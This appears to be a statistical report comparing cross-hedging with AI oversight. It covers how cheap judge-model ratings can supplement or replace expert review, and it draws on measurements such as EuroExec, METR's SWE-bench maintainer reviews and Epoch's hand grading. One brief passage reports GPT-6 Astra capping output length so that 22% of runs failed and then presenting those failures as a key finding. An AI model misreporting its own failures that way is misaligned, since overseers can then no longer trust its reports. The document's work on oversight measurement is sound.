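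The preliminary simulations also include options on a basket of both assets, so the traded asset is part of what the investor wants to hedge. At a correlation of 0.2 and with no trading costs, a hedge in one asset cut the standard deviation from 6.29 to 1.19 when that asset was 90% of the basket, and from 5.22 to 4.49 when it was half. At 40% of the basket, the hedge increased it from 5.26 to 5.44. These hedges also ignore the correlation, so a better-sized hedge would have helped at 40% as well.

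### A break-even correlation

Nanyonga and Davison do not calculate where the threshold lies between 0.8 and 0.99. This report derives a simple estimate from their score as follows.

Let σ now be the standard deviation of the unhedged position, not the volatility of a share. Suppose that hedging with the right asset removes all the risk, and that hedging with the wrong asset saves an amount c in trading costs. With the best hedge ratio, the wrong asset leaves a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ²), which lowers the score by λ times that amount. The wrong asset therefore wins when

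λσ√(1 − ρ²) < c,

or, for a positive correlation, when ρ > √(1 − (c/λσ)²).

Here λσ is the penalty for carrying the whole risk unhedged. If λσ is 1 and the wrong asset saves 0.2, the correlation has to be above about 0.98. If it saves 0.6, a correlation above 0.8 is enough. The correlation a substitute needs therefore depends on how large the saving is compared with the harm from the errors. If the saving is larger than λσ, the wrong asset beats the right one at any correlation, but then the right asset costs more than the penalty it removes, so not hedging also beats it.

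Suppose expert scores of AI outputs have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a company estimates that each point of typical error costs it $1 per output. Then λσ is $10. If replacing the expert with an automated rating saves $2 per output, the rating needs a correlation of about 0.98 with the expert scores. If it saves $6, a correlation of 0.8 is enough. This assumes the company knows the correlation and weights the rating correctly. With the unscaled ratio, the condition becomes λσ√(2(1 − ρ)) < c, and the thresholds are 0.98 and 0.82.

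A cost of 0.5% per trade lowered the average value by 1.23 over 252 trades, so a cost of 1% should lower it by about 2.5. With σ at 6.86 and λ at 2, the estimated break-even correlation is about 0.98. This agrees with the paper's simulations, in which the wrong asset, which is free to trade, beats the right one at a correlation of 0.99 and loses to it at 0.8.

The formula fits less well when λ is 0.5. It gives a break-even correlation of about 0.70, or 0.74 with the unscaled ratio, so the wrong asset should beat the right one at 0.8. In the paper's ranking at 0.8, however, the wrong asset comes last, behind the right asset and no hedge. Without the scores, it is impossible to tell how close the ranking was. The formula is best used as a rough guide to how the required correlation changes with the saving.

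### When the expensive hedge is imperfect too

The break-even formula assumes that the right asset removes all the risk, but an investor who trades at intervals is always left with some. If this error has a standard deviation of e and affects both hedges equally, and the mismatch between the assets is independent of it, the wrong asset wins when

λ(√(e² + σ²(1 − ρ²)) − e) < c.

The larger e is, the lower the correlation required of the wrong asset, because independent errors add as variances and the mismatch therefore adds less to the total error when e is already large. In the example with λσ = 1 and a saving of 0.2, an error of 20% of σ lowers the required correlation from 0.98 to 0.94. In AI oversight, a single hurried expert review is also an imperfect measure of careful expert judgement, which lowers the correlation required of a proxy for much the same reason.

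This matters for Nanyonga and Davison's results because hedging with the right asset leaves a surprisingly large error in their simulations. With 252 free trades, the error's standard deviation is 1.00, or 22% of the option's price. Larsson and Flohr (2011) simulated a similar one-year option with free trading in *Optimal proxy-hedging of options on illiquid baskets*. Their hedging error had a standard deviation of about 7% of the option's price with 100 trades and 2.4% with 1,000, which suggests between 4% and 5% with 252.

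With Nanyonga and Davison's parameters, a standard approximation gives an error of about 0.22 for 252 trades. An error of 1.00 would correspond to about 12 trades. The trading costs in the same simulation are roughly right for daily trading, so a mislabeled table can't be the whole explanation. The paper's formulas do not show where the extra error comes from.

The extra error makes the wrong asset look better than it should. In the case with a free wrong asset, a 0.1% cost on the right one, a correlation of 0.99 and 252 trades, the mismatch between the assets has a standard deviation of about 0.97. Added to an error of 1.00, it raises the total by 0.39, to 1.39. At λ = 0.5 that lowers the score by 0.20, which is less than the 0.24 saved in trading costs, so the wrong asset wins narrowly, as the paper reports. If the right asset's error were 0.22, the mismatch would raise the total by 0.77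 and lower the score by 0.39, and the right asset would win. With that smaller error and λ = 0.3, the two would be about level.

The free wrong asset's wins over the right asset at a 1% cost are more robust when the investor trades every day. Even at λ = 2, the mismatch would then lower the score by about 1.5, while avoiding the cost would raise it by about 2.5.

Larsson and Flohr also simulated imperfect hedges for an option on a basket of three shares. They hedged with only two of the shares, which together explained 95% of the basket's variation, and varied the gap between buying and selling prices from 0% to 5%. When this gap was large and trading was frequent, one of their two-share hedges lost less on average than an ordinary delta hedge with all three shares. They chose the holdings of that two-share hedge by numerical optimisation, and it used fewer shares in total.

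All three shares cost the same to trade, so the saving came from trading less, not from using a cheaper asset. The comparison also covers only the average loss, with no penalty for risk. A simpler two-share hedge based on delta lost only slightly more on average than the three-share hedge, but its losses had about twice the standard deviation.

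## Statistics of combining many cheap ratings with a few expensive ones

An overseer can have a judge model rate every output, have experts review a small random sample, and use that sample to correct for the judge's errors. A hedger who replaces the right asset with a cheaper one can't make this correction and must accept the mismatch. How much the overseer saves depends on 1 − ρ², the same quantity that limits a cross-hedge, where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's and the experts' ratings.

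### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose a company wants to know the average quality of 10,000 answers on a 100-point scale. A judge model rates all of them, and its average rating is 78. Experts review 100 answers chosen at random and give them an average of 71. The judge's average for the same 100 answers is 80, so its ratings are about nine points too high. The company subtracts nine from 78 and gets 69.

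This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI), a name from a 2023 paper in *Science* by Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors. The estimate has no bias, however poor the judge is, because the experts measure the judge's average error and the company removes it. The experts must review a random sample, because reviewing only easy answers would measure the judge's error on those answers rather than on all answers.

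The same calculation can start from the experts' average of 71. The judge rated the 100 reviewed answers two points higher than the full set, which suggests the sample happened to contain slightly better answers than usual. The company therefore lowers 71 by two points, to 69.

If the judge is unreliable, two points may be too large a correction. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies it by a weight, which this section calls h:

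estimate = (experts' average) + h × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on reviewed outputs).

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original PPI.

### The best weight is the hedge ratio

Let s be the expert's score for an output, f the judge's rating, and n the number of expert reviews. If the judge rates a very large number of outputs, its average over all of them is practically a fixed number, and the variance of the estimate is

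Var(s − hf) / n.

Apart from the division by n, this is the variance of a one-period cross-hedge. The same parabola has the same lowest point, so the best weight is

h* = Cov(s, f) / Var(f),

which is the minimum-variance hedge ratio. The variance that remains is Var(s)·(1 − ρ²)/n.

The two calculations match because both use a surprise in one quantity to offset a surprise in another. The hedger offsets a price move, and the overseer offsets sampling error, which arises when the experts happen to be given an unusually good or bad set of outputs. The overseer uses the judge's ratings to estimate part of that error and removes that part from the final estimate.

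Original PPI uses a weight of 1, so it corresponds to the naive one-for-one hedge. If expert scores and the judge's ratings have the same spread and a correlation below 0.5, original PPI is therefore worse than ignoring the judge.

With the best weight, n expert reviews are as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) reviews without a judge. The gain is a factor of 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5, 2.8 at 0.8 and 50 at 0.99. These are upper limits, because a real judge rates a finite number of outputs. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the formula for N rated outputs:

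effective number of reviews = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)).

In the company's case, with a correlation of 0.8, combining the cheap ratings with the 100 expert reviews estimates the average as precisely as 273 expert reviews alone would. If expert scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error of the average falls from 1 point to about 0.6.

The idea is much older than its current name. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to control variates, a way of reducing noise in simulations, and to the difference and regression estimators of survey sampling. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) applied control variates to language models before good judge models existed. It used automatic metrics such as BLEU, which correlated poorly with human judgement, and saved only 7–13% of the cost of human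 evaluation. By the formula, that saving implies a correlation of about 0.26 to 0.36 between the metric and a single human judgement.

### The weight has to come from the same few reviews

*PPI++* presents the tuned estimate as never worse than expert scores alone, which is true if the overseer knows the best weight or has enough expert scores to estimate it easily. However, an overseer with that many expert scores has little need for a judge.

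Mani and colleagues calculated that, if scores and ratings follow a normal distribution, the tuned estimate beats the experts' plain average only when the correlation between scores and ratings is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of expert reviews. The threshold is 0.24 with 20 reviews, 0.14 with 50 and 0.10 with 100. Below it, errors in the weight add more noise than the judge removes.

Using the same reviews to choose the weight and to calculate the margin of error also tends to make that margin too small. The overseer can avoid this by splitting the reviews in half, using each half to choose the weight for the other, and averaging the two results. Splitting raises the threshold to 0.35 with 20 reviews and 0.21 with 50.

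These thresholds are low, so having to estimate the weight is rarely a serious problem for a decent judge. It matters most for weak judges, which would improve the estimate little anyway.

### A judge no better than the model it rates

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) study how high the correlation can be for pass/fail scores when the model under evaluation is at least as good as the judge. They first prove that no unbiased method can get a more precise estimate from the same expert and judge scores than PPI with the best weight. The limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) therefore applies to every such method.

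If the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of each expert review.

When a model rarely fails, even a fairly accurate judge can make as many mistakes as the model does. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge agrees with the experts on all but 10 of the answers. In a favourable case, the judge catches all 10 wrong answers, and its mistakes are 10 correct answers that it marks as wrong. The squared correlation between its ratings and the experts' is then 0.44, and the gain is a factor of 1.8. If the judge instead misses five wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, agreement is still 90%, but the gain is only 1.25.

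The limit loosens as the judge improves relative to the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of expert reviews needed by up to a factor of four. Dorner and colleagues also extend the twofold limit to judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, but they prove this extension only for PPI, not for every unbiased method.

### High agreement can hide bias and a lack of information

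Dorner and colleagues show that a judge model's rate of agreement with experts, which people often cite in its defense, guarantees very little. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a judge approves a random 90% of its answers without reading them. The judge agrees with the experts 82% of the time and its average rating is correct, but its ratings have zero correlation with the expert scores, so they can't reduce the number of expert reviews needed.

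Agreement also puts only a loose limit on bias. A judge that agrees with experts on 90% of answers can overstate or understate a model's score by up to 10 points. If it overstates one model's score and understates another's, it can reverse their order even when their true scores are almost 20 points apart. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so without further assumptions, ranking them reliably would require an agreement rate above 99% for every model.

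A judge can rank models in exactly the wrong order. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and several models are right whenever the judge is right. These models then differ in accuracy only on questions that the judge gets wrong. On those questions the judge marks correct answers as errors, so it gives more accurate models lower scores.

Arawjo simulated comparisons between two AI systems and found that ordinary significance tests on uncorrected ratings produced the most false positives where numeric agreement with humans was high. A likely reason is that a judge with little random error but a small systematic bias gives a precise but wrong answer. For pass/fail scores, higher agreement did reduce the risk. But even with a Cohen's kappa (agreement adjusted for chance) of 0.81, conventionally called "almost perfect", about 37% of tests found a difference that did not exist, compared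 with an intended rate of 5%.

PPI can correct such a bias even if nobody knows its cause. In an example from Arawjo that uses synthetic data, a developer tells a model to write more plainly, which improves its answers by 1.5 points out of 25. But the judge scores long answers too high, and the plain answers are shorter, so it estimates a change of −0.08 points. The developer then scores 15 answers of each kind by hand, and the corrected estimate is a gain of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

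### Tests with models from 2023 and 2024

Dorner and colleagues also measured how many expensive ratings actual judge models could save. Their main test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They graded answers against a judge model's answers instead of the official answer key and compared the resulting scores with the true ones. The models came mostly from a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2024 and included GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B.

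The best possible gain stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the probabilities Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer, instead of its single choice, always increased the gain. This raised it slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 or Gemini 1.5.

GPT-4 judged six models on MT-Bench, where experts compare pairs of chatbot answers. The gain was below two for all six, though it was close to two for some.

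All these models are now old, so the measured gains are weak evidence about the judges of late 2026. The twofold limit depends only on how a judge compares with the model it rates, not on the year. A newer judge helps more with an old model, but the limit can return when that judge rates a still newer model.

Dorner and colleagues name several ways around this problem. For some tasks, checking an answer is much easier than producing one, so a judge that is less capable overall can still be more reliable than the model it evaluates. Developers may also have enough data to train a specialised judge. And many companies use small, cheap models, which a stronger model can judge well.

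### How many expert reviews to buy

So far the number of expert reviews has been given. An overseer with a fixed budget also has to decide how to divide it between experts and the judge. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share of outputs to send to the expensive rater:

p = √( (c/C) × E / (V − E) ).

Here c is the price of a cheap rating and C is the price of an expensive one. V is the variance of the expensive ratings, and E is the average squared difference between the two kinds of rating. Experts should review more outputs if the judge is inaccurate, and fewer if their time is expensive.

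If an expert review costs $5 and a judge's rating costs 2.5 cents, the price ratio is 1 to 200. If the judge's squared error is 30% of the variance, then p, the share of rated outputs that experts also review, is √(0.005 × 0.3/0.7), or 4.6%. To match the precision of 1,000 expert reviews, the company needs the judge to rate about 7,180 outputs and experts to review about 332 of them. This costs about $1,840, or 37% of the $5,000 that 1,000 expert reviews would cost. Expert reviews account for 90% of the $1,840.

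E includes any constant offset, so the overseer should correct the judge's average error before using the rule.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts from the required precision instead of the budget. If a study would need n* expert reviews without a judge, it still needs at least n*(1 − ρ²) with one, however many outputs the judge rates. Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the experts'. With n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.70 (ρ ≈ 0.84), the minimum is 60 expert reviews.

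In Kim's example, 65 expert reviews combined with 2,000 ratings from a judge give an estimate as precise as 200 expert reviews alone. With only 400 ratings, the study would need about 93 reviews. The next 1,600 ratings therefore save 28 reviews, but any number of further ratings could save only five more. If a review costs 200 times as much as a rating, the 65 reviews and 2,000 ratings together cost as much as 75 reviews, or 38% of the cost of 200 reviews. That is almost exactly the minimum cost under the rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues, since a ρ² of 0.70 corresponds to a squared error of 30% of the variance.

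Researchers have to estimate ρ² in advance, usually from a small pilot. Suppose the pilot estimate is 0.70 but the true value is 0.50. The 65 reviews then give the precision of about 126 reviews instead of 200. The study's final estimate is less precise than planned but still unbiased. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value of ρ².

PPI also treats the experts' scores as correct. If experts disagree because the standard is unclear, PPI accurately estimates their average score but does not resolve the disagreement.

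### Which outputs the experts should see

If a judge is reliable on some outputs and unreliable on others, expert ratings help more on the unreliable ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the optimal probability of sending an output to an expert is proportional to the judge's expected error on it, until that error reaches a threshold above which an expert should always review the output. To keep the average unbiased, the overseer gives extra weight to corrections from outputs that had a low probability of review.

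The method was tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons between chatbot answers, by estimating how often an early GPT-4 model beat Claude 2.1. To reach a typical error of five percentage points, it needed about 40% of the budget needed with the expensive rater alone. On a selection of especially easy and especially hard comparisons, it needed about 50%. The expensive rater in this test was the majority vote of ten evaluations by Gemini 1.5 Flash, not a human.

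A budget of 40% is a 2.5-fold gain, which exceeds Dorner and colleagues' twofold limit. The result is consistent with their work because the limit assumes that experts see a random sample and that the judge has no special advantage. Here the cheap rater was a small model, Gemma 3 4B, trained on other comparisons to predict Gemini's verdicts.

They also tested the method on AttributedQA, a question-answering dataset where people had checked whether each answer was correct and supported by its source. The method again beat human ratings alone, but choosing outputs by the judge's expected error was only slightly better than choosing them at random. The estimates of that error were poor. With perfect knowledge of where the judge was wrong, the savings would have been considerably larger on several datasets.

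Using the judge's own confidence to allocate human reviews can increase error. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, used that confidence to divide reviews among groups of outputs from 19 AttributedQA systems. Compared with reviewing the same share of every group, this reduced the squared error for 13 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but increased it by 71.7% for the worst-affected system. The judge gave one group of that system's answers almost perfect scores, so the rule cut the number of human reviews there from 25 to five, although people accepted only 77% of those answers.

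Liu and colleagues recommend a simpler method, in which the overseer sorts the outputs into about ten groups by their automatic score, has people review the same share of each group, and averages the human scores, weighting each group by its size. This method doesn't need the weight h, because the sample can no longer contain far too many outputs with high or low automatic scores. Without the groups, the squared error was 7% to 62% higher on three datasets of human preferences, and up to three times as high on AttributedQA.

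After grouping, the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. Grouping and PPI mostly use the same information, so an overseer who has done one gains little from the other. An overseer with a very small review budget needs fewer groups, because the average of only two reviews in a group is unreliable.

### When a cheap rating is worth its price

Survey statisticians were combining cheap and expensive measurements long before judge models existed, using a method called double sampling. For example, Ahmed and Bonham's *Optimum Allocation in Multivariate Double Sampling for Biomass Estimation* discusses how to divide a fixed budget between direct and indirect measurements of biomass. The same reasoning gives the lowest correlation with the expensive rating at which a cheap rating is worth buying.

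Suppose the judge rates N outputs and experts review n of them. With the best weight, the variance of the estimated average is

Var(s) × [ (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N ].

The first term comes from differences in quality that the judge cannot predict, which average out only over the expert reviews. The second comes from differences it can predict, which average out over all the rated outputs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) splits the variance the same way to calculate how many labels a study needs.

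Let r be the price of a cheap rating as a fraction of the price of an expert review. The total cost, measured in expert reviews, is n + rN. The cheapest mix has n/N = √(r(1 − ρ²))/ρ, and for the same precision it costs

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√r)²

times as much as using experts alone. The judge saves money if this is below 1, which for a positive correlation means

ρ > 2√r / (1 + r).

At a price ratio of 1 to 200, the break-even correlation is 0.14. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) gives example prices of $5 for a human judgement and at most one cent for an automated one. At that ratio of 1 to 500, a correlation of 0.09 is enough. If the cheap rating costs a tenth as much as the expensive one, as it might with a less qualified human reviewer, the correlation has to be above 0.57.

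When a cheap rating costs 1/200 as much as an expensive one, the rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues switches to reviewing everything only if the correlation between the two ratings falls to about 0.07. This applies when the overseer pays for the cheap ratings either way. An overseer who has not yet bought them does better without them if the correlation is between 0.07 and 0.14.

The table shows the cheapest mix at a price ratio of 1 to 200.

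| Correlation ρ | Largest gain per expert review | Share of outputs experts review | Cost compared with experts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 22% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 12% | 81% |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 5% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 3% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 1% | 4.5% |

A judge just above the break-even point saves almost nothing, and one with a correlation of 0.3 saves only 5%. That may not justify the work of building and testing the judge, which the formula leaves out. Arawjo therefore recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63). At that level, expert reviews in the simulations were worth about one and a half times as much. Arawjo advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.45).

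Kim is more favourable to weak judges and argues that even a modest ρ² reduces the number of reviews needed. Both are right about the arithmetic. With a ρ² of 0.1, a judge can save at most 10 reviews out of 100, and whether that justifies using one depends on what the reviews cost.

### Why replacement needs a much higher correlation

In the earlier break-even example, an automated rating needed a correlation of 0.8 to 0.98, depending on the saving, to replace the expert entirely, but it needs only 0.14 to supplement the experts. The threshold is lower mainly because the experts still measure the true target, so the overseer can use their ratings to correct the automated judge's bias and decide how much weight to give its ratings. If the judge is useless, that weight falls to about zero and the overseer loses only the money spent on its ratings.

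Without expert reviews, collecting more ratings does not reduce bias. Suppose a judge scores three points too high on average and expert scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. After a million ratings, the judge's average is still three points off. A random sample of about 11 expert reviews would be equally accurate, and a larger one would be more accurate.

The two thresholds also apply to different quantities. PPI estimates an average, such as the quality of a model's answers over a month, while the replacement formula concerns the error on each output. At a correlation of 0.8, a company can estimate its model's average quality for less than half the usual price, but its best guess about any one unreviewed answer still has 60% of the original typical error. An accurate average is therefore little help to a hospital that needs to know whether a particular piece of medical advice is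 safe.

The correction also depends on current expert reviews. The judge's bias can differ between models, so Dorner and colleagues estimate it separately for each one. An overseer likewise needs new reviews when the model or its users change.

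## Measurements of how closely cheap ratings track expert judgement

Automated ratings may track expert scores closely enough to replace the experts, or only closely enough to supplement them, depending on the task, how well the experts agree with each other, and whether the comparison covers single outputs or whole models. The measurements below apply to models that have not been trained to raise their ratings. Such training can lower the correlation between the ratings and expert scores.

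### Single outputs and whole models

Item-level correlation measures agreement on single outputs, and system-level correlation measures agreement on the average scores of whole models. The two can differ enormously.

Suppose a company compares several models whose true quality has a variance of 1. An expert's score for an answer equals the model's quality plus random noise with a variance of 9. A judge model's rating equals the same quality plus independent noise, also with a variance of 9. Each score has a total variance of 10, and the two scores share a variance of 1, so the item-level correlation is 1/10, or 0.10. If the company averages both scores over 900 answers per model, the noise variance in each average falls to 9/900, or 0.01, and the system-level correlation is 1/1.01, or 0.99.

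A company needs a high system-level correlation to rank models, and a high item-level correlation to decide whether a particular answer is safe to send. Training also depends on individual answers. A common method has the model write several answers to the same prompt and makes the higher-rated ones more likely, so the ratings have to distinguish between answers from one model. In the example, the judge's ratings have zero correlation with the expert's among answers from a single model, so the judge is useless for training even though it ranks models almost perfectly.

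Averaging ratings over many answers removes noise but not bias. Suppose the judge also scores some models too high and others too low, perhaps because of their writing style, and these errors have a variance of 1 across models. The item-level correlation barely changes, from 0.100 to 0.095, but the system-level correlation drops from 0.99 to 0.70, and rating more answers would hardly raise it.

The system-level figure also depends on which models are compared. If the company compares only leading models, whose true quality differs a tenth as much, the variance between them is 0.01. This equals the noise left after averaging 900 answers, so the correlation is only 0.5 even without bias. A rating can therefore reliably separate strong models from weak ones but fail to show which of the top two is better.

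### Six models and 413 business questions

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement at both levels. The team, from Sovrano AI, recruited 47 experts in finance, marketing, business and product management, who wrote 413 questions based on real cases in European companies. Six models answered every question. Two experts independently graded each answer with a five-part rubric and a checklist of required points, and ranked the six answers to each question. The grading took more than 4,000 hours. Another model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, then graded and ranked the answers in the same way.

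| Model | Rubric, experts (1–5) | Rubric, judge (1–5) | Checklist, experts | Checklist, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked the models in the same order as the experts did, with a system-level correlation of 0.99 for both the rubric and the checklist. This figure is imprecise because there were only six models, and the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.9.

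However, the judge exaggerated the differences between models. The experts scored the best and worst models 1.10 rubric points apart, while the judge scored them 1.82 apart. Multiplying the judge's gaps by a hedge ratio of 0.59 brings every model within about 0.1 points of the experts' score, whereas subtracting a constant would leave the gaps unchanged. An overseer needs some expert scores to find that ratio.

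Agreement was much weaker on single questions. Arnal and colleagues measured it with Kendall's coefficient, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. The judge scored 0.54 to 0.55 against the average of the two experts, so it ordered about 77% of pairs as that average did. It scored 0.47 to 0.51 against individual experts, while two experts scored only 0.34 to 0.43 against each other.

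Much of the judge's agreement with the experts could come from recognising the better models. The experts' average rank for each model ranged from 2.13 for Fable 5 to 4.87 for Mistral Large. Based on these averages, a fixed list that always put the six models in their overall order would have a Kendall coefficient of roughly 0.4 with an individual expert's ranking, compared with 0.47 for the judge. The list would be the same whatever the answers said, so it could not help anyone train a model.

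BLEU and ROUGE, older automatic metrics that count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text, tracked expert judgement less closely. On 32 questions for which experts had also written answers, the item-level correlation with the experts' rubric scores was 0.27 for BLEU and 0.37 for ROUGE. BLEU also ranked Opus 4.8 first, while the experts ranked it third.

### Empathy and advertisements

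Agreement can vary greatly within one subject. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) covers 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models rated them on 21 dimensions from four sets of guidelines.

Kumar and colleagues measure agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A value of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa with the median of the three experts ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, with a typical value of 0.60. Between pairs of experts, kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a typical value of 0.58.

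Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text. Their typical kappa was 0.77 for whether a reply gave practical advice and 0.76 for whether it explored the other person's experience, but only 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of that experience. The model tended to agree with the experts on the dimensions where the experts agreed with each other, which was much less true of the crowdworkers.

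A single agreement figure for "empathy" would therefore mislead an overseer. But sending more of the expert reviews to the judge's weak dimensions only slightly reduces the number of reviews needed. Kim calculated that dividing the reviews unevenly reduces their total number by up to 12.9% if a judge explains 80% of the variance on one dimension and 10% on another, and by barely 2% if the figures are 60% and 30%.

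A judge can also agree with a group more closely than most of its members do and still make large errors. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who were not advertising experts to rate how well ten kinds of advertisement would fit at 31 places in chatbot answers. GPT-5's ratings had a Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of scores, of 0.66 with the group's average. When Xu and colleagues compared each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, 29 of the 36 people agreed with the others less closely than GPT-5 did.

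Even so, GPT-5 tracked the group only about as well as the average of two randomly chosen participants did. A correlation of 0.66 leaves about 75% of the standard deviation unexplained. Adding more people improved the average substantially, but adding more language models helped only a little, probably because the models make similar mistakes.

Better models brought limited gains. Qwen3-8B, a small model, reached 0.55, GPT-4o reached 0.64, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both reached about 0.66.

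### Code that passes its tests

Automated tests are a proxy for whether code is good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives a model 500 real problems from open-source projects and runs tests on the code it writes. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares the test results with the decisions of project maintainers, who choose which changes to accept.

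Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know which changes came from AI. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR divided the acceptance rates for the models' changes by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent reviewing.

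After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the models' test pass rate, compared with 35 points without it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and about 23% would have been accepted, or 33% after the adjustment. Roughly half of the changes that passed would therefore not have gone into the projects.

The same figures imply an item-level correlation between passing the tests and being accepted of about 0.46, or 0.6 after the adjustment.

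Nearly all the tests' errors favoured the models. The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, across 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a solution to only one problem. Other tests can be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* points out that developers write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions.

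An overseer can't correct for this with a fixed discount, because the models failed for different reasons. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because the code did not solve the problem or broke something else. GPT-5's code quality was clearly worse than that of Anthropic's models. METR also found some evidence that acceptance rates were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that led the benchmark at their release.

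METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks.

### Two models with the same index score

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also grades models by hand on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the hand-graded tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

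The previous versions had shown no such gap a month earlier, when *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra an average of 65%.

These comparisons are too small to yield a correlation. The October test had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, its average over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 points would then be larger than chance usually produces, but its size would be very uncertain.

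A tie on an index is weak evidence that two models are equally good at a particular job, partly because an average hides which tasks each model is better at. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone. The index also uses different tasks from the ones Epoch graded by hand, so it could miss a difference in the quality of everyday work even if every benchmark score were accurate.

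Hand grading caught mistakes that an automatic score might overlook. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited output length so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under study. The hand-graded tasks are not a neutral sample of Epoch's work, because Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could already do acceptably most of the time. The remaining tasks are therefore harder for models than the original set.

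### When the human ratings are noisy too

A low correlation between a judge and an expert may be due to noise in the expert's scores. Experts get tired, interpret instructions differently and sometimes make mistakes, which lowers every correlation that involves their scores.

Let t be the careful judgement that the overseer cares about. An expert's actual score is s = t + e, where the noise e is unrelated to t and to the judge's rating f. The noise leaves the covariance of s and f unchanged but makes s more variable, so

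Corr(s, f) = Corr(t, f) × √R, where R = Var(t)/Var(s).

Random error in an expert's scores lowers their measured correlation with cheap ratings. Psychologists call this attenuation and correct for it by dividing the measured correlation by √R, where R is the reliability of the expert's scores. An overseer can estimate R by having two experts score the same outputs, because the scores of two equally reliable experts with independent errors have a correlation of R.

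In EuroExec, the correlation between two experts was 0.52 for checklist scores and 0.29 for overall rubric scores. Even a perfect judge would therefore correlate at only 0.72 (√0.52) with one expert's checklist scores and 0.54 (√0.29) with one expert's rubric scores. A judge whose true correlation is 0.9 would appear to have a correlation of 0.65 on the checklist and 0.48 on the rubric.

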